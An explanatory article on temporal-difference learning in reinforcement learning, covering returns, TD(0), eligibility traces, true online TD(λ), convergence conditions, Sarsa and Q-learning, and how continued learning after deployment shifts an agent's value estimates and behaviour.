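# Temporal-difference learning and how it changes an agent's values while it runs

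## Rewards, values and agents that keep learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most of a numerical reward. The agent uses TD learning to improve its predictions of how much reward it will receive. It makes a prediction, acts, and then makes another prediction from its new situation. It uses the second prediction to correct the first, without waiting for the final outcome.

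Engineers usually turn learning off before they deploy an agent. If they leave it on, the agent keeps revising its estimates of which situations are worth reaching and acts on the revised estimates, so its behaviour can change between January and June even though nobody has edited its code. People disagree about whether such an agent has acquired new goals or has only become better or worse at pursuing its old ones. Much of the disagreement depends on what exactly has changed inside the agent, and explaining that requires a few technical terms.

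### States, rewards and returns

Suppose a robot carries parcels around an office building. Its state at any moment is the information available to it, which here is its location, its battery charge and whether it is carrying a parcel. An action is a choice open to it in that state, such as calling the lift or driving to the charging point. After each action, the robot enters a new state and receives a reward, which is a single number. The designers might set the reward at +10 for handing over a parcel and −1 for every minute on the way. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers.

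A robot that looked only at the next reward would never set out, since every delivery begins with minutes that cost it a point. What the robot tries to make large is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, write the return from time t as

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

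Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the robot drives for two minutes and delivers in the third, its rewards are −1, −1 and +10. With γ at 0.9 the return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1, or 6.2. With γ at 0 only the first −1 counts, and with γ at 1 the return is the plain sum, 8.

The reason for discounting is partly technical. Barto's handbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* describes it as the simplest mathematical way to handle an agent that may run for an unlimited number of steps. Without discounting, an endless series of rewards can add up to infinity, and infinite totals can't be usefully compared. With γ set to 0.9, a reward of +1 at every step adds up to exactly 10. γ can be 1 when every attempt, called an episode, comes to an end, as in a board game.

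Returns have one property on which TD learning rests. The return now equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next moment onward:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

After its first minute, the robot in the example has a remaining return of −1 + 9 = 8. The return from the start is then −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, the same as before. So a good estimate of the later return provides most of what is needed to estimate the earlier one.

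### Three things that are easy to confuse

The robot also needs a rule for choosing actions in each state, and this rule is its policy. A policy may be fixed ("always take the lift") or may give each available action a probability. Once there is a policy, one can ask how much return to expect from any given state, and the answer is the value of that state. In symbols, with π for the policy and E for an average over everything that might happen,

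vπ(s) = Eπ[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

The value function assigns a value to every state. A related function, qπ(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In practice the agent does not know the true values, so it uses learned estimates, and these are usually what people mean by an agent's value function. A value in this sense is a forecast in the same units as reward, and has no direct connection to moral values.

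A state's value often differs from its immediate reward. Sutton and Barto give the example of an agent that wanders at random on a grid of 25 squares, with γ at 0.9. Any move from square A earns +10, any move from square B earns +5, and an attempt to leave the grid earns −1. The value of A is only 8.8, less than its reward, because the move from A takes the agent to the bottom of the grid, where it is likely to run into the edge. The value of B is 5.3, slightly more than its reward, because the agent then has a fair chance of reaching A or B again. Likewise, an empty corridor can have a high value for the delivery robot, even though it gives no reward itself, because rewards tend to follow.

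The robot can now choose between two routes. The lift route takes two minutes of driving if the lift is waiting and four if it is not, for returns of 6.2 and 3.1. The ramp always takes three minutes and returns 4.6. As long as the lift is waiting on three trips out of four, the lift route is worth about 5.4 on average and the robot should use it. Then a new tenant moves in upstairs, and the lift is waiting on only one trip in four, so the lift route is now worth about 3.9. A robot that keeps learning will lower its estimate for the lift route as the slow trips accumulate, until the estimate falls below 4.6 and the robot switches to the ramp.

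The reward function in this story never changed, and still gives +10 for a parcel and −1 for a minute. The estimated value of the lift route changed, and then the policy did. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, makes the same distinction. It describes rewards as primary and values as secondary, since values are only predictions of reward and would not exist without it. But it adds that agents choose their actions based on values, which they must estimate and re-estimate from their observations over their whole lifetime.

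The reward function is outside the agent, even when the hardware that computes it is inside the robot. In the textbook's convention, anything the agent cannot change at will is part of its environment. The reward must be part of the environment because it defines the task. An agent may know exactly how its rewards are computed and still be unable to change the rule. The value function belongs to the agent, which learns by changing it. Sutton and Barto advise designers to keep hints about how to do a task out of the reward function, since a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture pieces and lose the game. They suggest putting such hints in the initial policy or initial value function, which later experience can overwrite.

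### Learning at the end and learning at every step

The most direct way to learn values is to wait for the full return. When the robot completes a delivery, it calculates the return that followed each state it passed through and moves its estimate for that state toward it. Methods of this kind are called Monte Carlo methods, and with enough visits to each state, their averages converge to the true values. However, a robot stuck outside the lift for ten minutes learns nothing from the delay until it has delivered the parcel, and in a task that never ends, the full return is never available.

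TD learning corrects its estimates while the robot is still on its way. When the robot reaches the lift and finds a queue, its estimate of the return ahead drops, and it can immediately lower its estimate for the lobby, where it started. Correcting one estimate with another is called bootstrapping. Each correction also includes the reward just received, which keeps the method from being circular.

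Sutton and Barto's first illustration is a program that plays tic-tac-toe against an imperfect opponent. The program keeps a table with its current estimate of the chance of winning from each position. Won positions have a value of 1, lost or drawn positions have a value of 0, and all others start at 0.5. On most turns the program makes the move that leads to the highest value, but occasionally it picks another move at random to try positions it would otherwise never reach. After each non-random move, it shifts the earlier position's value toward the later position's value by a small fraction of the difference, called the step size. The table therefore changes during a game, and the values along a losing line of play start to fall before the game ends.

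If the programmer shrinks the step size suitably over time, the estimates converge, for any fixed opponent, on the true chances of winning under the program's best play. If the step size never shrinks all the way to zero, the estimates never fully settle, but the program can also cope with an opponent who slowly changes style.

### From checkers to backgammon

The idea behind temporal-difference learning was in use before it had that name. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that scored board positions and adjusted its scoring based on positions further ahead. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play better than the person who had programmed it. Samuel wrote that the program started with only the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete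 and partly redundant list of features that might matter, with no indication of how much each one counted or whether it was good or bad. Playing better than its programmer was a modest standard, and the much improved program he described in a sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, still could not outplay checkers masters.

Samuel had built a program for one game. Sutton first stated the method in general form in his 1988 paper *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, where he treated it as a way to learn any prediction whose outcome arrives late. He also proposed TD(λ), a version in which a single correction can adjust several earlier estimates.

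Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, then tried TD(λ) on backgammon. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) recalls that board games had been a popular testing ground for machine learning since Samuel's program and Claude Shannon's proposal for a chess-playing one. Backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ positions, far too many for a table, so Tesauro's program, TD-Gammon, used a neural network instead. This is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes a description of the board and outputs an estimate of who will win. Adjusting the weights after one position also changes the estimates for similar positions, including ones the program has never seen.

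TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself. After each turn, the learning rule changed the network's weights to bring the previous estimate closer to the new one, and at the end of a game it used the actual result in place of the new estimate. The weights started out random, so the network played randomly at first. *Temporal Difference Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, one of Tesauro's early reports, describes networks with no built-in knowledge that reached a strong intermediate level and played better than comparable networks trained on a massive set of examples from human experts. The next gain came from adding human knowledge in the form of hand-crafted input features. *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* (Tesauro, 1994) describes a version with such features that was, by Tesauro's own estimate, "extremely close to the world's best human players".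 Sutton and Barto write that the program eventually surpassed them, although in 1998 it narrowly lost a 100-game series to the world champion.

### Frozen agents and agents that keep learning

TD-Gammon's weights changed after every turn through hundreds of thousands of practice games, but they were fixed when it competed against human opponents. By then it was a frozen agent, one whose learned parameters no longer change once it is at work. A frozen agent still responds to what it meets, so a frozen delivery robot will go round an obstacle. But the robot will treat the same state the same way however much time has passed, and if the lift slows down, it will still prefer the lift.

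How often an agent learns is separate from how long it keeps learning. TD-Gammon updated at every step and then stopped for good, while a deployed robot might update only at the end of each delivery but never stop. An agent learns online if it updates its parameters from experience as the experience arrives. Continued updating after deployment is what matters for the question of changing goals.

Agents have normally been frozen after training. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue against this practice in *Position*. They call it "train-then-fix" and find it in the field's best-known successes, including the Go program AlphaGo, the racing agent GT Sophy and controllers for stratospheric balloons. They attribute the success of frozen agents to their tasks, which were stable, easy to simulate, or too short for the world to change from what the agent had learned. When the world does change,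 performance declines until engineers retrain the agent, then starts to decline again. They favor agents that keep updating their policies wherever a trustworthy reward signal remains available, and cite a driver-matching system at the ride company Lyft as a working example.

Behdin and colleagues also consider the objection that a fixed policy is safer because people can test it thoroughly before relying on it. They answer that a fixed policy degrades as conditions change or else needs human intervention, and that both carry risks. This is a fair point about competence, but it does less to address the worry about predictability. People who tested a frozen robot in January still know in June how it will choose in the states they tested, but they can't know this about a robot whose estimates have changed since the test.

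If the values an agent acts on keep changing, do its goals change too? In the case of the lift and the ramp, the natural answer seems to be no. The robot's goal is still delivery, and it has only learned something about the lift. Sutton and Barto's textbook supports this reading. Under its reward hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising expected cumulative reward, and the reward function hasn't changed. Other cases are harder. Suppose a run of odd experiences has left the robot with a very high value estimate for the loading bay, so that it drives there whenever it can and parcels go undelivered. One could still say that its goal is delivery and that it is badly mistaken about how to achieve it. But its value estimates would be a better guide than its reward function to what it will do next.

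## How one step of experience changes a value estimate

The delivery robot would not come to overrate the loading bay all at once. Its estimates move a little at a time, and in the simplest version of TD learning, called TD(0), every movement follows one rule:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the stored estimate for the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has just entered, and r is the reward it received in between. As before, γ is the discount factor. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old entry in the agent's table of values.

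The sum r + γV(s′) is the target of the update. It is a newer estimate of the return from s, made one step later, when one of the rewards is no longer a guess. The TD error, usually written δ (delta), is the target minus the old estimate:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

A positive TD error means the step went better than the agent predicted, so V(s) goes up, and a negative error brings it down. If α is 1, the target replaces the old estimate, and if α is 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to the target.

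*Temporal-Difference Learning*, the chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook that introduces the rule, sets out the order of events within a step. The agent picks an action according to its policy, takes it, and observes the reward and the new state. It then looks up V(s′), computes the TD error and changes V(s), so it corrects its estimate for a state only after taking a step from it. The new state becomes the current one, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. The state that ends an episode always has a value of 0, because no reward can follow.

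Suppose the robot's estimate for the lobby is 5. It drives for a minute, receives a reward of −1, and finds a queue at the lift, a state it values at 4. With γ at 0.9, the target is −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6, and the TD error is 2.6 − 5 = −2.4. If α is 0.1, the estimate for the lobby drops from 5 to 4.76. The estimate for the queue stays at 4 until the robot moves on.

### A chain of three states

In a simple example task, every episode starts in state A, moves to B, then to C, and ends. The only reward is 1, received on leaving C. With γ at 1, each state has a true value of 1. In this example, α is 0.5 and every estimate starts at 0.

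In the first episode, the agent leaves A with no reward and arrives in B, whose estimate is 0, so the TD error is 0 and nothing changes. The same happens between B and C. The agent receives the reward when it leaves C, so the TD error is 1 and V(C) rises to 0.5. In the second episode, the agent moves from B to C, which is now worth 0.5, so V(B) rises to 0.25. V(C) then rises to 0.75. V(A) first changes in the third episode.

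Monte Carlo learning, by contrast, waits for the full return before updating its estimates. In the same episodes, a return of 1 followed every state, so after the first episode Monte Carlo learning moves all three estimates halfway from 0 to 1.

| After episode | A, TD(0) | B, TD(0) | C, TD(0) | A, B and C, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
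| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Monte Carlo learns faster than TD(0) in this chain. With twenty states, TD(0) would not change the first state's estimate until the twentieth episode. But every episode here brings the same return, so a single return is perfect evidence of a state's value. In most tasks, returns vary by chance, and a single return is much weaker evidence.

### How the two methods divide up a surprise

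The textbook chapter compares the methods using the example of a drive home from work. The "rewards" are minutes elapsed, and the value of a state is the expected time still to go. The driver leaves the office expecting a trip of 30 minutes. Rain raises the forecast for the total trip to 40, a quick run on the highway lowers it to 35, and a slow truck on a narrow road raises it back to 40. The trip takes 43 minutes.

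On leaving the highway, the driver expected the rest of the trip to take 15 minutes, but it took 23. Once the driver is home, Monte Carlo learning computes an error of 8 minutes for the highway exit and, with α at 0.5, raises that estimate by 4 minutes. TD(0) uses the forecast from the next point on the route, behind the truck. By then, 10 minutes have passed since the exit and the driver expects 10 more, for a total of 20. The error is therefore 5 minutes, and the driver could raise the estimate by 2.5 minutes while still on the road.

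The other 3 minutes turn up one step later, because the estimate made behind the truck was 3 minutes too low. More generally, if the values stay fixed during an episode, the Monte Carlo error for a state is exactly the discounted sum of the TD errors from that state onward:

Gₜ − V(Sₜ) = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + γ²δₜ₊₂ + …

At the highway exit, the Monte Carlo error of 8 minutes is the sum of the TD errors from there onward, which are 5, 3 and 0 minutes. Monte Carlo learning uses all 8 minutes to update the value of the highway exit, while TD(0) uses 5 minutes for that update and 3 to update the value of the state behind the truck. The textbook remarks that the 4-minute Monte Carlo correction is probably too large, since the truck was probably bad luck. The truck also contributes to the TD(0) correction at the exit, but less.

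The methods trade bias against variance. A target is biased if it is wrong on average, and it has high variance if it varies a lot from one occasion to the next. The full return is an unbiased target, but *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (van Seijen, Mahmood and colleagues, 2015) notes that its variance is typically very high, which can make learning slow. The TD(0) target depends on chance in only one step, so it usually varies much less, but it inherits any error in V(s′). In the three-state chain, the target for A was 0 in the first two episodes, when it should have been 1.

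### Why the outcome can be the worse evidence

An existing estimate can be a better learning target than the actual outcome. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gives the example of a board game in which a certain position is known from long experience to end in a loss nine times out of ten. A player reaches a position never seen before, moves from it into the bad position, and then happens to win. Learning from the outcome makes the new position look like a winning one. TD(0) instead moves the new position's estimate toward the bad position's 10% chance of winning, which is closer to the truth because the lucky win had nothing to do with the new position.

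Sutton also describes how this can fail. Suppose the bad position leads to a win whenever the new position came before it. TD(0) would then estimate the new position's value wrongly, because it relies on the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends only on the current state and not on how the agent got there. This property might not hold for a robot whose state includes its location but not the weight of its parcel, if heavy parcels slow it down later.

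Sutton measured the advantage with a random walk along a row of seven positions, A to G. Each walk starts in the middle, at D, and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches either end. The outcome is 0 at A and 1 at G, and the learner predicts the chance of finishing at G from each position. The correct probabilities for B to F are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6.

Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and used them to compare seven versions of TD(λ), with λ (lambda) set to 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. This parameter sets how far back a correction reaches. At 0 the method is TD(0), and at 1 it makes the same total corrections as learning from the outcome. He scored each version by its root mean squared error, a measure of the typical distance between the predictions and the right answers.

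In one experiment, Sutton presented each training set repeatedly, updating the estimates after each complete pass until they settled. The error was lowest with λ at 0 and highest with λ at 1 (outcome learning). Sutton reported a standard error of about 0.01 for each result and called the difference between outcome learning and the other versions highly significant.

Under repeated presentation, outcome learning finds the predictions with the smallest squared error on the training data, but these were the worst predictions of the walk's true probabilities.

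Sutton and Barto explain this with eight episodes, few enough to check by hand. One starts in state A, moves to state B with no reward, and ends with no reward. Six start in B and end with a reward of 1. The last starts in B and ends with no reward. The problem is to estimate the values of A and B without discounting.

B is easy, since six of its eight visits brought a reward of 1, which makes 3/4. For A, the two methods disagree. If the learner goes through the data repeatedly, its estimates settle when the corrections for each state add up to zero. For B both methods require

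6(1 − V(B)) + 2(0 − V(B)) = 0

and so V(B) = 3/4. A has only one visit. The return after it was 0, so Monte Carlo learning requires 0 − V(A) = 0, and A is worth nothing. TD(0) requires 0 + V(B) − V(A) = 0, and A is worth 3/4.

The Monte Carlo answer fits the one visit to A exactly. The TD(0) answer also uses the seven episodes that never touched A, because they contain information about B, and A led to B. You would get the same answer by building a model of the process from the observed frequencies (A always leads to B, and B gives a reward of 1 three times in four) and calculating the values in that model exactly. This is the maximum-likelihood model, the one that makes the observed data most probable. Sutton proved more generally that TD(0) converges to the values of this model when the data are presented repeatedly and the step size is small enough.

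If the process has the Markov property, the estimate of 3/4 should predict future episodes better than 0. Someone who suspected that starting in A lowers the later reward would prefer 0, and a single visit to A isn't enough to tell which estimate is right.

TD(0) also reaches its answer with little memory and computation. Sutton and Barto point out that storing the model takes memory proportional to the square of the number of states, and computing its values in the usual way takes time proportional to the cube. For 1,000 states, that means on the order of a million stored numbers and a billion computational steps. TD(0) stores only one number per state.

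The proof covers data that the learner goes through repeatedly. An agent that learns as it runs usually sees each experience once, and the theory for that case is weaker. Sutton and Barto repeated the random walk with immediate updates, and TD(0) did consistently better than Monte Carlo learning over the step sizes they compared. They suggest that TD(0) may be faster because each update moves the estimate toward a better final answer, but add that nothing more definite can be said about the relative efficiency of the two methods.

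### Using more than one step

TD(0) still has the weakness that appeared in the chain. In one of Sutton and Barto's runs of the random walk, every estimate started at 0.5. The first episode ended on the left with no reward and changed only the estimate for the leftmost state, which dropped to 0.45 with α at 0.1. Every earlier step had led from one estimate of 0.5 to another, so the TD error was zero.

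An obvious remedy is to wait for a few more rewards before falling back on an estimate. The n-step return uses n real rewards and then the stored value of the state reached:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(Sₜ₊ₙ)

When n is 1, this is the TD(0) target. If n reaches past the end of the episode, the target is the full return. On the chain of three states, a two-step method moves B and C to 0.5 after the first episode and leaves A at 0. A three-step method moves all three to 0.5, as Monte Carlo learning does.

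The choice of n places the method between the two extremes. A larger n includes more observed reward in the target and relies less on the value estimate at the end, which usually reduces bias. But each extra step adds randomness, so the variance tends to grow. The agent also has to wait n steps before making its first correction in an episode.

TD(λ) averages over all the n-step returns instead of picking a single n. Its target, the λ-return, gives the one-step return a weight of 1 − λ, the two-step return (1 − λ)λ, the three-step return (1 − λ)λ², and so on. The weight left when the episode ends goes to the full return. With λ at 0.8, the target for A in the chain is 0.2 times the one-step return, plus 0.16 times the two-step return, plus 0.64 times the full return. In the first episode the stored values are all 0 and the full return is 1, so the targets are 0.64 for A, 0.8 for B and 1 for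 C. With α at 0.5, the estimates should move to 0.32, 0.4 and 0.5.

This description of the method is called the forward view, because each state's target depends on what happens after it. An agent can't follow this description literally and still learn at every step, because computing even one target requires the whole episode.

### Eligibility traces

The practical version works backwards. The agent keeps a second number for each state, called its eligibility trace, which records how recently and how often the agent has been there. All traces start an episode at 0. At every step, the agent does the following:

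1. It multiplies every trace by γλ, so that older visits count for less.
2. It adds 1 to the trace of the current state.
3. It acts, observes the reward and the next state, and computes the ordinary one-step TD error δ.
4. It changes the estimate of every state, not just the current one, by α times δ times that state's trace.

On the chain, again with λ at 0.8, the first two steps produce no TD error, so the estimates don't change. When the agent leaves C, A's trace has faded from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0.64, B's trace has faded to 0.8, and C's trace is 1. The TD error is 1, so with α at 0.5 the estimates for A, B and C become 0.32, 0.4 and 0.5. These match the forward view's results, but the agent computed them without looking ahead or storing the episode.

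When λ is 0, only the current trace remains, and the method reduces to TD(0). When λ is 1, the traces fade only through discounting, and the method behaves like Monte Carlo learning. Sutton and Barto note that this form, TD(1), is more useful than ordinary Monte Carlo learning because it works in tasks that never end and lets the agent learn from something very good or very bad in time to change its behaviour within the same episode.

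The bias and variance of TD(λ) lie between those of TD(0) and TD(1). Raising λ makes the update depend less on stored estimates and more on the rewards actually received. The best λ depends on the task and on how often the agent can use its data. In his second random-walk experiment, Sutton presented each training set only once, with every prediction starting at 0.5 and an update after every walk. With the best step size for each version, the smallest error came from λ near 0.3 rather than λ = 0, which had done best before, and λ = 1 was again the worst. Sutton explained that TD(0) is slow to pass information back along a sequence. This does no harm when the learner can repeat the data, because the information travels back one more step with each pass.

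Sutton also considered updating the states of each finished sequence in reverse order, so that each update uses the corrected value of the next state. On the chain, one backward pass of TD(0) moves C to 0.5, B to 0.25 and A to 0.125. He thought this should give the best predictions when the data are already in a database. An agent learning during an episode can't do this because the sequence hasn't ended.

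### Making the two views agree

The forward and backward views matched exactly on the chain, but they don't always. The estimates change during the episode, so part of a TD error may come from the learning itself rather than from the agent's experience. Sutton pointed this out in 1988 and warned that in extreme cases it could make learning unstable. A second problem arises when the agent keeps returning to the same state, because each visit adds to a trace that may not have faded much.

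Van Seijen and colleagues show how severe this problem can be with a one-state task. The agent stays in the state for some number of steps, then leaves with a reward of 1. Both γ and λ are 1. If the agent stays for six steps, the trace reaches 6. With α at 0.5 and a starting estimate of 0, the final TD error of 1 raises the estimate to 0.5 × 6 = 3, although no return in this task exceeds 1. More episodes of the same length would push the estimate further off. A much smaller step size avoids the problem but often makes learning slow.

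An older fix was to reset the trace of a revisited state to 1 instead of adding 1 to it. This keeps the trace from growing, but it loses some of the benefit of looking several steps ahead. In another of their small examples, van Seijen and colleagues found that the method with this fix behaved exactly like TD(0) for every value of λ.

The paper uses an online version of the forward view to define what the estimates should be in the middle of an episode. After each step, the agent returns to its estimates from the start of the episode and redoes all of its updates, using λ-returns cut off at the current step. The targets improve as more of the episode becomes available. In the one-state task, the estimate moves halfway toward 1 six times in a row, reaching about 0.98. The definition is good, but running it as a program is impractical because the work per step grows with the length of the episode.

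Harm van Seijen and Sutton introduced an efficient equivalent, called true online TD(λ), in 2014. It computes each new set of estimates directly from the previous one, with two changes to the ordinary method. For a table of values, these changes simplify to the following.

The first is in how the trace grows. When the agent visits a state, the new trace is not γλ times the old trace plus 1, but

e(s) ← (1 − α)γλe(s) + 1

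In the one-state task with α at 0.5, the trace goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and never exceeds 2. After six steps it is about 1.97, and half of that is 0.98, the same result as redoing all the updates. The extra factor of 1 − α accounts for the overlap between repeated moves toward the same target.

The other change accounts for estimates that shift during the episode. When the agent arrived in its current state, it used that state's estimate as part of the target for earlier states. If the update has since changed the estimate, those earlier corrections are out of date. True online TD(λ) passes the difference back along the traces.

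The resulting estimates equal those of the online forward view at every step and for any step size, whereas ordinary TD(λ) only approximates them when the step size is small. The equivalence holds for tables and for linear methods, in which an estimate is a weighted sum of features of the state, but not for neural networks in general. Van Seijen and colleagues report that computing time increases by a small fraction in some cases and nearly doubles in others.

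The methods were compared on randomly generated prediction tasks, data from a prosthetic arm and an Atari video game, with the parameters of each method tuned. In these tests, true online learning was often faster than the older versions and never slower. All the versions make identical updates when λ is 0, because each is then TD(0). They also make identical updates for any λ when the values are kept in a table and no state comes up twice in an episode, as in the chain of three states.

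### When the estimates settle

With a table of values, the estimates of TD(0) converge on the true values with probability 1 under three main conditions. The policy must stay fixed, the agent must visit every state again and again without end, and the step sizes must shrink in a suitable way. (The rewards also have to be well behaved, and either γ is below 1 or every episode eventually ends.)

The requirement on step sizes has two parts. If αₖ is the step size at the k-th update of a given state, then

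α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞  and  α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

*Temporal Differences*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, uses the running average to explain the two convergence conditions, which are that the step sizes αₖ have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum. If αₖ is 1/k, both conditions hold, and each update leaves the estimate equal to the plain average of all the targets so far. The infinite sum allows an estimate to recover from any starting value and any run of misleading targets. If the steps shrank too quickly, say as 1/k², the estimate could stop short of the correct value. The finite sum of squares makes the later steps small enough for the noise to die out. A constant step size fails this second condition, so the estimates keep changing.

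A plain average isn't ideal for TD learning, because early targets come from poor estimates and later ones are better. The same textbook suggests step sizes that shrink more slowly, such as αₖ = 10/(9 + k), which begins at 1 and is still 0.5 at the eleventh update. This gives recent experience more weight and still satisfies both conditions.

TD learning can reach the true values even though it corrects estimates using other estimates. The true values are the only ones at which the average TD error is zero in every state, and discounting shrinks errors. If no estimate is off by more than 5 and γ is 0.9, the average target for any state is off by at most 4.5, because the target uses the actual reward and multiplies the error in the next estimate by 0.9. Repeated updates can therefore bring the errors toward zero. In tasks without discounting, the fixed value of 0 at the end of each episode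 similarly helps reduce them.

Samuel's checkers program shows what can happen when value estimates aren't tied to final results. As Sutton describes it, the program moved the score of each position toward the score of the next but never set the score of a finished game to its result. If the program had given every position the same score, it would have had no error to correct. Samuel added a fixed term for the difference in pieces, which made useless scoring less likely but still possible, and he saw the program get worse during long periods of self-play.

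Sutton proved in 1988 that, with a small fixed step size, the predictions of TD(0) are correct on average in the long run, although each one keeps varying with recent experience. He left open what happens when the step size shrinks. Sutton and Barto report that others have since proved that linear TD(λ) converges under the usual step-size conditions, provided that the agent learns about the policy it is following.

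When values are stored in a table, the bias from bootstrapping disappears in the limit, so λ affects how quickly the estimates become accurate but not their final values. Linear methods with too few features to represent the true values keep some bias permanently. Sutton and Barto give an upper bound on their final error, measured as a weighted mean square, of (1 − γλ)/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the features allow. For γ = 0.9, this factor is 10 when λ is 0, 2.8 when λ is 0.8 and 1 when λ is 1. Although the bound is lowest at λ = 1, Sutton and Barto say this is often the poorest choice in practice. The bound applies only after unlimited experience, and until then variance matters too.

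The fixed policy and the endless visits are the hardest conditions for a working agent to meet. When new estimates change the delivery robot's policy, the true values change too. If the robot switches from the lift to the ramp, it stops collecting evidence about the lift, and its last estimate of the lift stays in the table even if it is no longer right.

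## How changed values change what the agent does

The TD(0) rule estimates how good each state is, but it does not choose actions. To choose actions using state values, an agent must also be able to predict where each action leads, which the tic-tac-toe program could do from the rules of the game. An agent that can't predict this can instead store an estimated value, written Q(s, a), for each action in each state. The simplest way to use these estimates is greedily, by always taking the action with the highest one.

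Suppose an agent at a junction values going left at 1.00 and going right at 0.95, with α at 0.1 and γ at 1. It goes left, receives no reward and arrives in a state worth 0.2. The TD error is 0 + 0.2 − 1.00 = −0.8, so the estimate for left falls by 0.08, to 0.92. The next time the agent reaches the junction, it goes right. The estimate for right has not moved, and the reward function is the same as before. (Whether the agent now has a different goal is a separate question.)

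A small change in one estimate reversed the choice because a greedy agent uses only the order of its estimates. If the estimate for right had been 0.90, the same update would not have changed the choice. The difference between the best and second-best estimates is called the action gap, and choices with a small gap are easy to reverse.

Agents that are still learning usually aren't fully greedy. An ε-greedy agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε (epsilon) and takes the greedy action otherwise. With ε at 0.1 and two actions, the update at the junction lowers the probability of going left from 95% to 5%. A Boltzmann policy changes more gradually because it gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where a higher temperature τ (tau) makes the choice more random. The same update lowers the probability of going left from 62% to 43% with τ at 0.1, and only from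 51% to 49% with τ at 1.

In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) use this property to make separately trained agents behave alike. They prove that if the temperature rises in proportion to the largest disagreement between two sets of action values, the resulting policies can differ only by a limited amount. On 18 simulated control tasks, a method based on this result reduced the divergence between training runs by two orders of magnitude, though the agents needed somewhat more experience to learn. The proof also covers one agent's values before and after an update, but the experiments compared separate runs.

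### Sarsa and Q-learning

The state after the left turn had a single value of 0.2 in this example. In practice it would offer several actions with different values, and the agent needs a rule for which one to put in the target. Sarsa uses the value of the action that the agent actually takes next:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γQ(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)]

Sarsa is named after the five items in its rule: S, A, R, S′ and A′. It is on-policy, meaning it learns the value of the behaviour the agent is following, including the agent's random moves.

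Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, uses the highest value available in the next state, whatever the agent does there:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

This makes it off-policy. It estimates the return of the best possible behaviour while the agent behaves in some other way.

Suppose the state after the left turn offers two actions, worth 0.2 and 0.6, and an ε-greedy agent randomly takes the worse one. Sarsa uses the value of the action taken, 0.2, as its target, so the estimate for left falls to 0.92 and the agent comes to prefer right. Q-learning uses the higher value, 0.6, so the estimate falls only to 0.96 and the agent still prefers left. A variant called Expected Sarsa averages the values of both actions, weighted by their probabilities, so its target doesn't depend on which action the agent happens to take. With ε at 0.1, that target is 0.95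 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.58.

Both methods update at every step, so experience can change behaviour within the same episode. Sutton and Barto describe a task in which a bad policy could keep the agent in one place forever. A Sarsa agent gets out because each wasted move lowers the estimated value of that action until another action looks better.

When values are stored in a table, an update to Q(S, A) affects the agent's choice only when the agent is next in S. Even then, Sarsa can lag one action behind, because it chooses its next action before the update, whereas Q-learning chooses afterwards. Suppose a greedy agent at the junction tries to go left, meets a closed door, stays where it is and receives −1. Under either method, the target is −1 + 1.00 = 0, and the estimate for left falls to 0.90. The Q-learning agent then turns right, but the Sarsa agent has already chosen left again, so it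 retries the door.

### Two routes past a cliff

Sutton and Barto compare the methods on a grid where a cliff runs along the bottom edge between the start and the goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, except stepping off the cliff, which gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. There is no discounting, and both agents are ε-greedy with ε = 0.1.

The Q-learning agent learns the shortest route, right along the edge of the cliff, while the Sarsa agent learns a longer one through the upper part of the grid. The Sarsa agent gets more reward per episode during learning, because the Q-learning agent's random moves sometimes take it over the cliff.

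With four possible actions and ε at 0.1, an agent on the edge of the cliff has a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each move, so it loses an average of 2.5 points per move, before counting the extra moves after a restart. Walking one row higher adds only two moves to the whole trip. Sarsa's estimates reflect the danger because some of its targets include the value of a step off the cliff. Q-learning's targets use only the value of the best next action, which on the edge is to keep walking.

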